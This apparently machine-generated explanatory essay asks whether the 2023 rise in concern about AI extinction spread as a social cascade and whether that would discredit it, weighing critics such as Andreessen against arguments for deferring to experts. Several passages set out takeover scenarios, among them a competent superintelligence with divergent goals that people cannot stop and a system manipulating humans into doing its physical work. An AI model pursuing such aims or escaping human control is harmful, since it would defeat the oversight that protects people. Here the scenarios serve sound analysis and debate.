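# Can the 2023 surge in AI risk concern be justified if it spread as a cascade?

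## What happened in 2023 and what a cascade is

In 2023, the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity spread within months from specialists to front pages and government statements. Critics said that people had adopted the belief because others held it rather than because of the evidence, which social scientists call a cascade. If the critics were right about how the belief spread, could the people who held it still have been reasonable, or even correct?

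Some people worry that engineers may one day build AI systems that outperform people at most tasks, including planning and persuasion, and that nobody might be able to stop such a system if it pursued an aim its makers did not intend. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell gave a similar warning in 2014, as Brookings recounted in *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025). In 2023, many more prominent people voiced this worry publicly, and officials responded faster. The "2023 surge" means the rapid rise in public, expert and official attention to extinction-level AI risk from early 2023 to the end of the year.

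### From the pause letter to Bletchley

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft and Google launched rivals in February 2023, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It urged all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but also worried about propaganda and lost jobs. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign open letter*, 2023).

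On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. Today's chatbots grew out of his research on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of many connections. He wrote that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

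On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), including Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not signed. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan observed that extinction risk had already gone mainstream, since Downing Street had invoked it and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. They thought other AI risks deserved the attention more.

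On 1 and 2 November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where delegates from the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, but did not mention extinction.

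### Three kinds of cascade

Economists' definition of an information cascade comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). A cascade occurs when a person who has seen others' choices does best to copy them, whatever the person's own information suggests. That information, meaning what the person knows apart from what others say or do, is usually called a private signal.

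Two restaurants stand side by side in a town full of visitors. One couple has heard something mildly good about the one on the left and goes in. A second couple has heard the same and joins them. A third couple has read a review that slightly favours the one on the right, but they see four people eating on the left and nobody on the right, decide that four diners are probably better evidence than one review, and go left. Everyone after them does the same. The later diners are behaving sensibly, but their choices don't show what they had heard, because they would have gone left anyway. A full dining room may therefore be hardly better evidence about the food than the first two couples were.

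Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, used a looser definition in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In their version, an informational cascade occurs when people with incomplete information base their beliefs on the apparent beliefs of others, so the third couple need not have read any review. This matters for 2023 because most newspaper readers, journalists and legislators had no meaningful private signal about whether GPT-4 was a step towards disaster, but they could see who had signed. The pause letter's signature count was public and growing, and had reached 27,565 by 5 May, according to a copy from the Future of Life Institute. The extinction statement also spread in sequence, much as the diners' choices did. Its organisers showed it to Hinton and a few other well-known experts, and from there, according to Roose, it reached the big laboratories,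 where some employees added their names.

Order alone proves little, though. Engineers at those laboratories had more private information about AI than almost anyone, and Kuran and Sunstein expected that a cascade might not sway people in that position. The pause letter is also hard to interpret, because many of its signers did not think that AI threatened human existence and signed to draw attention to other harms, as the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. Anyone who concluded from the signature count that thousands of informed people feared extinction was mistaken.

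People can join a reputational cascade without changing their minds. Suppose the director of a firm unveils a new logo and two senior managers praise it. The rest of the room thinks it is ugly, but each person expects to be seen as difficult if they object, so they nod or add a compliment. Everyone has then endorsed a logo that almost nobody likes. Kuran calls this kind of public misstatement under social pressure preference falsification.

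The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* described this sort of pressure, but running against concern. Its preamble said that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and everyone knows that the others know it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had confided their worries only in private. If he was right, researchers had spent years in a reputational cascade of silence, and the apparently sudden conversion in May was partly people admitting to an old opinion. Hendrycks was hardly a neutral witness, since any campaigner would like to have hidden support, but Hinton's stated reason for leaving Google does fit his account.

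Once three chief executives had signed, the pressure could have reversed, pushing people to endorse the statement. An employee whose boss had signed faced no penalty for signing too and might have faced one for mocking the statement. There is little sign of this pressure among academics or at rival firms. The Center for AI Safety noted in its own press release (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. Lazar and his co-authors published their objections within the day, and the Science Media Centre, a British press office that passes scientists' comments to journalists, collected others. Maria Liakata, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the centre that extinction risk deserved discussion but that fake content, job losses and the concentration of power were more severe dangers. Professors who feared for their standing would not have said so publicly. It is harder to know what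 junior staff at the laboratories kept to themselves.

Kuran and Sunstein's own contribution is the availability cascade, which combines the two processes just described with the availability heuristic. This is people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Suppose a burglar breaks into one house on a quiet street, and the owner posts photographs of the smashed door to the neighbours' group chat. People discuss it for a week, somebody recalls a suspicious van, and those who doubt that there is a crime wave keep quiet for fear of seeming callous. By the end of the month half the street has bought alarms, though the burglary rate may not have changed.

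Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start cascades "availability entrepreneurs." These people focus attention on a problem and frame events to advance an agenda, which may be selfish or altruistic.

Critics of the 2023 surge use this description of the three, and it fits that year's media coverage well. Weiss-Blatt dated the turning point to February, when Roose published a column in the New York Times about an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In her account, coverage then grew into a contest for the most outlandish headline, with a TIME cover in June that read "The End of Humanity". She cast the organisations behind the two letters as the entrepreneurs, with wealthy donors behind them. The extinction statement's press release contains a small example of the loop she had in mind. It cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's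 future, and presented the experts' statement as affirming that growing sentiment. The public's alarm was used to support the experts' alarm, which journalists then reported back to the public.

The Bletchley text fits a cascade less well. Governments that were merely repeating what they had heard in May might have used the word "extinction", but the delegates agreed on milder wording that also covered deliberate misuse. However, diplomats often soften language, so the milder wording may not reflect independent judgment.

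### How it spread, whether it was justified, whether it was accurate

Calling the surge a cascade is a claim about how a belief spread. People often also take it to mean that those who adopted the belief had no good reason to, and that the belief was wrong. Any of these three claims can be true without the others.

A belief is justified if the evidence a person had at the time supports it well, and accurate if it matches the facts. A family woken by a smoke alarm is justified in believing that the house is on fire, even if the belief is false because a spider in the sensor set off the alarm. A man who believes a plane is unsafe because the digits of its flight number add up to thirteen has no justification, even if the plane does have a cracked fuel line that no one has noticed, which makes his belief true.

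Accuracy works slightly differently for probabilities. Few of the people who signed in May thought extinction was certain. They had a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, and no single outcome can show that a credence of 5 percent was right or wrong. Here, a probability is accurate if it matches what the best available evidence supports. Someone in 2023 could have held a well-justified credence of 5 percent on the evidence people had then, even if better evidence that no one yet had would have supported half a percent or 30 percent.

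The same belief can also be justified for one person and not for another. Hinton knew the technology from working on it. A legislator might have had only the signatures of famous scientists and the conspicuous absence of LeCun's, and some readers will have had only a magazine cover. All of them might have ended the year with the same credence, but there is no reason to expect that they were all justified or all unjustified.

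Kuran and Sunstein distinguished how a belief spreads from whether it is justified. "There is nothing irrational about participating in an informational cascade", they wrote, because people who know little about a risk stand to gain by taking guidance from others, even though false beliefs can spread that way. Their list of social changes that display availability cascades includes McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights, which few people would judge alike. They chose harmful episodes for their main case studies, which may be why the term now sounds like an accusation. In *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a critic of alarm about AI, called their idea the most important he had met in twenty years. But he too cautioned that nobody can judge how important a topic is "by the presence, or size, or absence, of a cascade".

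### Cascade or shared reaction

Everything so far has taken for granted that there was a cascade. That is a hypothesis about 2023, and it has a serious rival.

At dusk, drivers on a motorway switch on their headlights within the same quarter of an hour. Someone counting headlights from a bridge would see a few, then dozens, then all of them, a curve that looks like contagion even though each driver is responding to the dark. The 2023 surge in concern could have had a similar common cause in ChatGPT and GPT-4, which millions of people could try for themselves. In May, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote that worries about AI outsmarting people had intensified with the arrival of highly capable chatbots.

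Hinton's case shows how one act can support either reading. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reported his resignation and said he had "officially joined a growing chorus of critics", which makes it sound as if he was following others. Hinton himself told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans* (Hamilton, 2023) sets out his reasons. He said that GPT-4 has far fewer connections than a human brain yet knows hundreds of times more than any one person, so perhaps it has a better way of learning. He also said that such systems can pass copies of what they know to each other almost instantly. These reasons are private signals in the economists' sense, whether or not his inferences are right. But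 they are also his own account of why he changed his mind, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

To confirm the cascade hypothesis, a researcher would have to find people who adopted the belief by following others, either against their own information or without any. Suppose an engineer tried GPT-4, was alarmed, gave some weight to Hinton's opinion as well, and signed a public statement on AI risk. She was in a cascade only if she would have signed even after finding GPT-4 unimpressive. If her own evidence could have changed her decision, she was sensibly learning from others, which is not a cascade.

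The two explanations of the 2023 surge predict different things. If people were reacting to the technology, concern should have risen even among those who used the chatbots and never heard of the letters, and people should mostly cite what the systems can do as their reason. If they were following each other, concern should have tracked exposure to the signers, and people should mostly cite names. A reputational cascade would leave a gap between what people said in public and what they told an anonymous questionnaire, which is why surveys of AI researchers matter so much here. Bikhchandani and colleagues used cascades to explain why mass behaviour is fragile. A crowd that is following two early movers may reverse course after a modest piece of news. Concern based on thousands of separate judgements should be harder to dislodge, unless the technology itself disappointed.

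The timing of the surge, the evidence people cite most often, is almost no help in deciding whether it was a cascade. GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared about a week apart, so a monthly chart of headlines would look the same either way.

Concern may also have spread as a cascade in some groups but not in others. Kuran and Sunstein allowed for local cascades, which run through one profession or circle of activists without spreading to the rest of society. The researchers warning of danger that spring disagreed about what the danger was, as Fortune (2023) reported two days after Hinton's announcement. People who simply copy a belief tend to copy its content too, so this disagreement is some evidence against a cascade among the researchers. Many people who read about them had nothing else to go on, and for those readers a cascade in Kuran and Sunstein's looser sense is the more likely explanation.

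## The case that a cascade discredits the beliefs it spreads

Many of the people who came to fear extinction from AI in 2023 had little evidence beyond other people's alarm, and several critics thought this was a good reason to discount their fear. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his investment firm, a16z. He wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic", meaning a social contagion that convinces people the technology will ruin the world. He told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

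A month earlier, Grady and Castro (2023) had described what they called the Tech Panic Cycle in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The cycle begins when campaigners warn about a technology that few people know. Fear climbs as journalists, threatened industries and politicians repeat the warnings, then falls once the public gets used to the technology and the campaigners move on to something newer. Grady and Castro traced the cycle through printed books, recorded sound and film. In 1927, for instance, a physician at the University of Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro thought that fear of generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request, was still climbing.

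Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, prefers the word "technopanic". Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley applied it to the 2023 surge in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), using Thierer's 2013 definition, "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. An intense response to a real danger would also fit that definition.

### Why fear might spread whatever the facts

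News outlets compete for readers, and fear attracts them. Grady and Castro cite a March 2023 Vice headline saying that GPT would affect the jobs of 80 percent of American workers. The researchers Vice was citing had estimated that it could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80 percent of workers. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reported that Steve Rose, an editor at the Guardian, noticed that his paper's piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case counterpart.

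Campaigners also had money. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt estimated that organisations in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good they can with limited resources, had spent half a billion dollars on AI extinction risk since 2014. One of them, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had supplied over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds. She also wrote that nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds came from Musk. According to her 2024 paper with Thierer and Barkley, however, Musk was the institute's main funder until 2021, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin then gave it $665.8 million. Both accounts support her point that the money came from a few rich donors.

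AI companies may gain from fear too. Weiss-Blatt calls this "AI Panic Marketing", because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Her example is a New York Times profile of Anthropic's anxious employees, published the day the company launched its chatbot Claude 2. Andreessen suspected a different commercial motive. He divided the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the two groups that favoured Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely believed in the cause, while SiliconANGLE (2023), describing his essay, said the bootleggers took advantage of the hysteria. In AI, the bootleggers would be firms that want rules to keep out competitors. Grady and Castro had a similar suspicion about Musk, who founded a rival laboratory within a month of signing the pause letter.

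Some of the rewards are social. Andreessen quoted the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He thought some of the people building AI were boasting in the same way. He wrote that others belonged to a cult and believed what its members believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute devoted to AI risk and had warned of it for years, told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", but he spoke out more when people listened.

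All of these rewards would exist even if AI were harmless, because frightening headlines would still attract readers and frightened donors would still give money.

### The argument step by step

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, meaning an argument that people should give up a belief because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. None of the critics sets it out formally, but their case comes to this:

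1. In 2023, the belief that AI could cause human extinction spread by a process that would have spread it whether or not it was true.
2. If a process would have spread a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that the belief spread gives no support to it.
3. So the spread of the belief in 2023 gives no support to it.
4. Some people hold the belief, or hold it as strongly as they do, only because it spread.
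5. So those people should lower their credence to whatever their other evidence supports.

Suppose parents at a school pass around a message warning that a local bakery puts nuts in bread it labels nut-free. One mother receives it from eleven friends, then learns that they all forward every warning without checking it. The eleven messages give her no evidence beyond whatever the first sender knew, because she would have received them even if the bread were nut-free.

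Statisticians would express this as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Say the mother had thought there was a 5 percent chance that the bread contained nuts, which is odds of 1 to 19. If she took the eleven messages to be four times as probable if the warning was true, her odds would rise to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17 percent. Now that she knows the ratio was close to 1, she should go back to about 5 percent, but not to zero, because she hasn't learned anything reassuring about the bread.

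The second step is therefore sound, and most of the dispute is about the first. The pause letter gives the first step some support, since many signers were worried about other harms. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues noted that one of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The list of names could still grow and frighten readers.

But the critics' own accounts also contain evidence against the first step. Newspapers wanted readers long before 2023, and by Weiss-Blatt's count the donors had been paying since 2014, yet the surge came only after ChatGPT. Grady and Castro wrote that the fervour depended on the new tool's popularity and availability. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also pointed out that journalists had spent years attacking Facebook over disinformation and teenagers' mental health without anyone accusing Mark Zuckerberg of wiping out humanity. The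 incentives were much the same, so they can't be the whole explanation. Either the advocates' long campaign or something about the technology made the difference.

The surge would probably have been smaller if GPT-4 had been as clumsy as earlier chatbots, though a harmless chatbot might have caused a similar stir. The first step of the argument is easier to defend in a weaker form, that the belief would have spread almost as easily if it were false. That supports only a smaller cut in credence. How much smaller depends on whether the abilities that impressed people in 2023 were evidence of extinction risk at all, which we can't learn from media incentives.

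The fourth step limits whom the argument applies to. It covers a reader who knew only that famous scientists were worried, but not Hinton, if his reasons about how machines learn were really what moved him, or Yudkowsky, who held the belief long before it spread. Andreessen's talk of a cult is in effect a second debunking argument, aimed at people like Yudkowsky. He supported it by matching their beliefs to a description of groups that expect the end of the world, but he did not show how any particular person came to hold those beliefs.

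### From "no evidence" to "false"

The conclusion of the numbered argument is only that the surge adds no evidence for the belief, not that the belief is false. Most of the writers who call the surge a panic say explicitly that the label doesn't establish that the belief is false. Andreessen allowed that a moral panic can form around a legitimate concern. Grady and Castro wrote, "The point is not that all concerns are invalid", and Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors said that calling a response a technopanic does not make the technology harmless.

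James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, was less careful. In the center's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he called the extinction claim "nonsense with no basis in fact" and went straight on to why people make it. To conclude that the claim was false because it spread through panic, he also had to assume that alarms which spread this way are nearly always wrong. He supported this with a list of failed alarms, including a 1964 prediction of an age of famine and warnings in the 1970s that the earth could not sustain four billion people.

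The record of past alarms may be less one-sided than Lewis's list implies. The list includes a pundit who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which Lewis counts as a false alarm because Covid-19 killed 7 million. The pundit overstated the deaths, but a warning of a deadly pandemic made just before one arrived fits poorly in a list of imaginary catastrophes. Grady and Castro also admitted that some feared harms never came because "society and markets often adapted". An alarm can look foolish afterwards because it led people to take precautions.

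The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, appealed to a broader record: everyone who has ever predicted the end times has been wrong. That is true, but nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who looks back will find that all such predictions failed, whether the danger was large or small. By the rule in the second step of the debunking argument, that record is almost no evidence that the next prediction will fail.

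### Arguments that don't depend on the cascade

Critics can also argue directly that the extinction scenarios are implausible. In the a16z essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing something is. He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it isn't alive.

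This argument works against the film version of AI risk, in which a machine wakes up and turns vengeful, but it is much weaker against the version that worried researchers usually give. Tegmark, whom Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors quote as an example of extreme rhetoric, said that a superintelligence would probably drive people extinct "because it turned competent" while its goals differed from theirs, not because it had become evil or conscious. A chess program isn't alive and wants nothing in the way an animal does, but it will still beat most people who play it. The danger depends on whether engineers will build systems that pursue aims effectively and whether people will be able to stop them. Andreessen assumed that people would stay in control, which the other side doubts.

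He also asked what would falsify the extinction hypothesis, and how anyone would know that danger was getting close. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, AI researchers at Google and at universities in Montreal who are also sceptics, partly answer him in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat, and that none of these applies to AI as it stands. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep them alive unless machines took over mining, shipping, power generation, chip manufacture and the building of data centres. Each step towards that would give people a chance to see the danger and intervene.

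This argument is much better than the category error because Richards and colleagues say what would have to change. Its weakest part is their reply to an obvious objection, that a clever system could persuade people to do its physical work. They recommended teaching people about AI and building tools against manipulation, as with email scams. That may be sensible, but it is weak protection against a system that they assume outperforms people at almost every mental task.

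Critics also compared worry about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even the tiniest risk would outweigh every other priority. The comparison fits someone who thinks the probability of extinction is minute and wants to act anyway, but not someone who puts it at 5 percent, which is high enough to matter even if the loss is finite.

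None of these arguments depends on how the belief spread. Machines rely on human miners and electricians to the same degree whether everyone who signed the extinction statement copied the previous signer or reached the view alone. The arguments do depend on the state of the technology, so a critic who relies on them has to check them again as AI and robots improve.

### What a motive to exaggerate shows

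Andreessen wrote that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", but he then questioned the believers' motives because he considered their position so extreme. He said AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers" and advised readers to treat their statements accordingly.

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that she needs a new roof. His word is weak evidence, because he would earn thousands from the job and might have said the same about a sound roof. But his motive gives her no reason to think the roof is sound. To find out, she should inspect it or ask someone who wouldn't profit from replacing it. Similarly, a motive to exaggerate can bring the likelihood ratio of someone's testimony close to 1, but it doesn't make the claim less probable than it was before they spoke.

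A researcher's belief may also have come before the salary, since people who fear a danger often look for work on it and donors who share the fear hire them. The critics have a better point about the number of people raising the alarm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, told a reporter that interest in extinction risk had been "very strategically funded", as Weiss-Blatt and colleagues noted. If grants drew students into the field, the public may have heard many people whose views all came from a few donors. That would strengthen the claim that the surge was poor evidence of the risk, even if all of them were sincere.

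Sincerity is easier to judge when people give something up to make a claim, as Hinton did when he left his post at Google. OpenAI pledged in July 2023 to spend 20 percent of its computing power on controlling superintelligence, which Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors treated as marketing. Keeping the pledge would be expensive but announcing it was not, so the announcement alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI was sincere. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts people who sincerely fear extinction with organisations that survey the public to find which message turns it against AI. A slogan chosen this way is evidence of what frightens voters, but it is very little evidence about AI. Honest campaigners also test slogans, so the practice doesn't prove that these organisations disbelieve their message.

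A possible motive for bias can be a useful reason to examine a claim more closely, as in a dispute over a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics objected because the group had taken money from effective altruist funders. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. Neither the funding nor Grace's piece shows whether the results were biased. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a more useful objection. He declined to take part because some questions told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task.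 Another team could test that objection by rewording the questions and seeing whether the answers change.

The motive argument applies to the critics as well. A writer at the technology blog Disconnect pointed out that Andreessen's firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before he announced that AI would save the world. A Google vice president co-wrote the checkpoint argument with three others. Critics use alarming language too. Thierer described authoritarian government control over computing as a "very real existential risk", in contrast to the hypothetical one from AI. If an interest in the outcome were enough to dismiss a speaker, readers would have to dismiss much of the reassurance along with much of the alarm and would be left with the direct arguments.

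### The critics since 2025

Some later critics have focused on money. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes companies' constant claims that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is months or weeks away as central to their pitch to investors. In April 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), called worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" in *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers*. He admitted at the start that he doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. His dismissal depends on that belief, so someone who rejected it would have little reason to find the marketing charge decisive.

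Matthew Scherer made a similar case in the LPE Project article *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*. He criticised the American senator Bernie Sanders for saying in a February 2026 speech that "some very knowledgeable people" feared an existential threat. If Sanders relied only on those people's word, the debunking argument applies to him better than to any scientist who signed the 2023 statement. Whether he should then be less confident depends on how those people reached their view.

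In February, City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) kept to the older theme and drew the strong conclusion again, stating that predictions of a falling sky "are wrong".

Weiss-Blatt's account has shifted. In Techdirt at the end of 2023, she wrote that the extinction camp had taken over the AI industry, media coverage and regulation. In a later issue of her newsletter, quoted in Reletter's *AI PANIC* listing, she wrote that years of extinction narratives had "failed to resonate with the public". Both could be true if the cascade spread mainly among editors and officials. In that case, fewer people would hold the belief only because it spread, so the debunking argument would apply to fewer people than the word "panic" suggests.

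Doctorow and City Journal published months before alarm rose again in September 2026. Grady and Castro's cycle implies that fear should fade as people get used to a technology, and by then the public had been using ChatGPT for nearly four years. They did allow for "micropanics" set off by scandals and new features, so a defender of the cycle could call the new alarm one of these. But if the cycle is compatible with both fear that fades and fear that returns, it can't help anyone tell a false alarm from a justified one. Andreessen asked the believers what would falsify their hypothesis, and it is fair to ask Grady and Castro the same question.

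## The case that the surge was a reasonable response

People who can't assess AI for themselves may do well to move towards the views of people who can. If so, much of the public's change of mind in 2023 was sensible even where it was second-hand. This would include newspaper readers who knew only that famous scientists were worried, the group against whom the debunking argument works best. How sensible the change was depends on what the scientists based their worry on, and on whether they became worried in 2023 or had been worried earlier and only then said so publicly.

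### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree when the novice can't check their claims. He imagined a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The man has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. So a listener can learn how far to trust a speaker without becoming an expert on the subject.

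Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice might have: how well the experts answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. In 2023 credentials didn't help in choosing between the most famous names, because Hinton and Bengio, who were worried, had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, who wasn't. Interests helped a little. Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. By that standard Hinton became a better witness when he left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he had said he couldn't speak freely about AI safety while the company paid him.

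Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A layperson today can't check an astronomer's claim that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can. Someone who keeps getting such claims right earns trust on claims that nobody can check yet. No one has a record of correctly predicting human extinction, so the nearest substitute for a novice in 2023 was researchers' record of predicting AI progress, which was poor. Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and he called the new chatbots' language skills "completely unexpected". Such errors are a reason to distrust experts' forecasts generally, but the error that had just come to light was an underestimate of AI progress.

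The obvious objection to deference is that the experts disagreed sharply, so a novice who defers to Hinton alone has picked the expert she finds most alarming. When Hinton left Google, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that neither LeCun nor Bengio quite agreed with him.

When experts disagree, however, there is reason to end up somewhere between them, and most people didn't start there. Suppose a reader had never considered extinction from AI before 2023 and in effect gave it no chance. She learns that some leading researchers put the risk at 10 percent and that others think it practically zero, and she trusts the second group twice as much as the first. Averaging their views with those weights gives her a credence of about 3 percent. Averaging is crude, but it is hard to think of a sensible method that would leave her at zero. Bengio similarly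 recommended combining all the views consistent with facts and logic, including those one disagrees with.

This defence supports only a modest change of mind. A reader who went from indifference to near certainty of doom in the spring of 2023 wasn't deferring to the experts as a group.

### One voice or many

The novice could also have considered how many people agreed, since hundreds of names on the extinction statement seem more convincing than two or three. Goldman doubted that such counts are strong evidence on their own. A guru's thousand followers add no evidence to the guru's opinion, just as the forwarded warnings about the bakery added none to the first.

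He put the point as a condition on probabilities. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a claim H. Y's agreement adds to the evidence that X has already supplied only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X if Y is as likely to share X's false beliefs as X's true ones. Y's agreement then adds no evidence, even if Y follows X only 40 percent of the time. Y's agreement does add evidence if Y is more likely to share X's true beliefs. Y can meet this condition by reaching the belief separately, as a second eyewitness does, or by hearing X's reasons and looking hard for flaws in them. In the second case, Y depends on X but would have caught some of X's mistakes.

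The philosopher David Coady rejected this principle in *When experts disagree* (2006). One of his examples, described in Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is a weather forecaster whom sensible people trust because they know the forecaster's record. These people can't predict the weather, but they may be good judges of who can, so their trust makes the forecast more credible to a newcomer. Coady calls this ability to judge forecasters meta-expertise. In a later book, *What to Believe Now*, he applied the idea to climate science. He argued that even if most climate scientists had taken their conclusion about human-caused warming from a few colleagues, their acceptance of it would still count as evidence, because they can tell which colleagues are competent. Alexandra (2014) found this argument persuasive in a review of the book.

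Jennifer Lackey went further, arguing that philosophers have no sound principle for discounting dependent opinions, at least among people who are equally well placed to judge. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* tests her view with the example of a logic exam. A cheat looks at his neighbours' papers and sees that Beth and Chad have given one answer and Anna another, but he also saw Chad copy from Beth. Lackey would say that Chad's agreement adds evidence if he checked Beth's working, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic. If Chad would have copied anything, his agreement adds none, but she would attribute that to his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

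Barnett replies with a hypothetical case. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and everyone applies their own carefully. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, even though nobody copied anybody and nobody was irrational. Once he knows one strut-watcher's answer, he can predict all the others, so he learns nothing from hearing them.

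The chicken example is a bigger problem for the extinction statement than the guru example. Few people think that the hundreds of professors and engineers who signed it were acting like cult members. But many of them had similar training, had read the same arguments and had tried the same chatbots, so they could have made the same mistake without copying each other. For example, they could all have been misled by the chatbots' fluency if fluent language is a poor guide to general intelligence. Coady's point restores some of the statement's value as evidence, since engineers who had followed Hinton's work for years could judge him better than the public could. How much value remains depends on how many of the signers would have refused to sign if the danger were not real.

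### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

The public's deference to experts would have been poorly justified if the first experts to voice concern were also following others. Hinton and Bengio each explained in 2023 why they had become worried. Their reasons include evidence about AI systems, general arguments and, in Bengio's case, the opinions of colleagues.

Bengio described the evidence in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and was reassured to find some. Within a month or two he was impressed instead and thought the best systems had largely mastered language. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent almost a decade trying to bring into neural networks. He suspected that its makers had changed nothing fundamental and mainly used more computing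 power and more or better data. He had also been working for over two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap, a possible route that most readers of the news did not know about.

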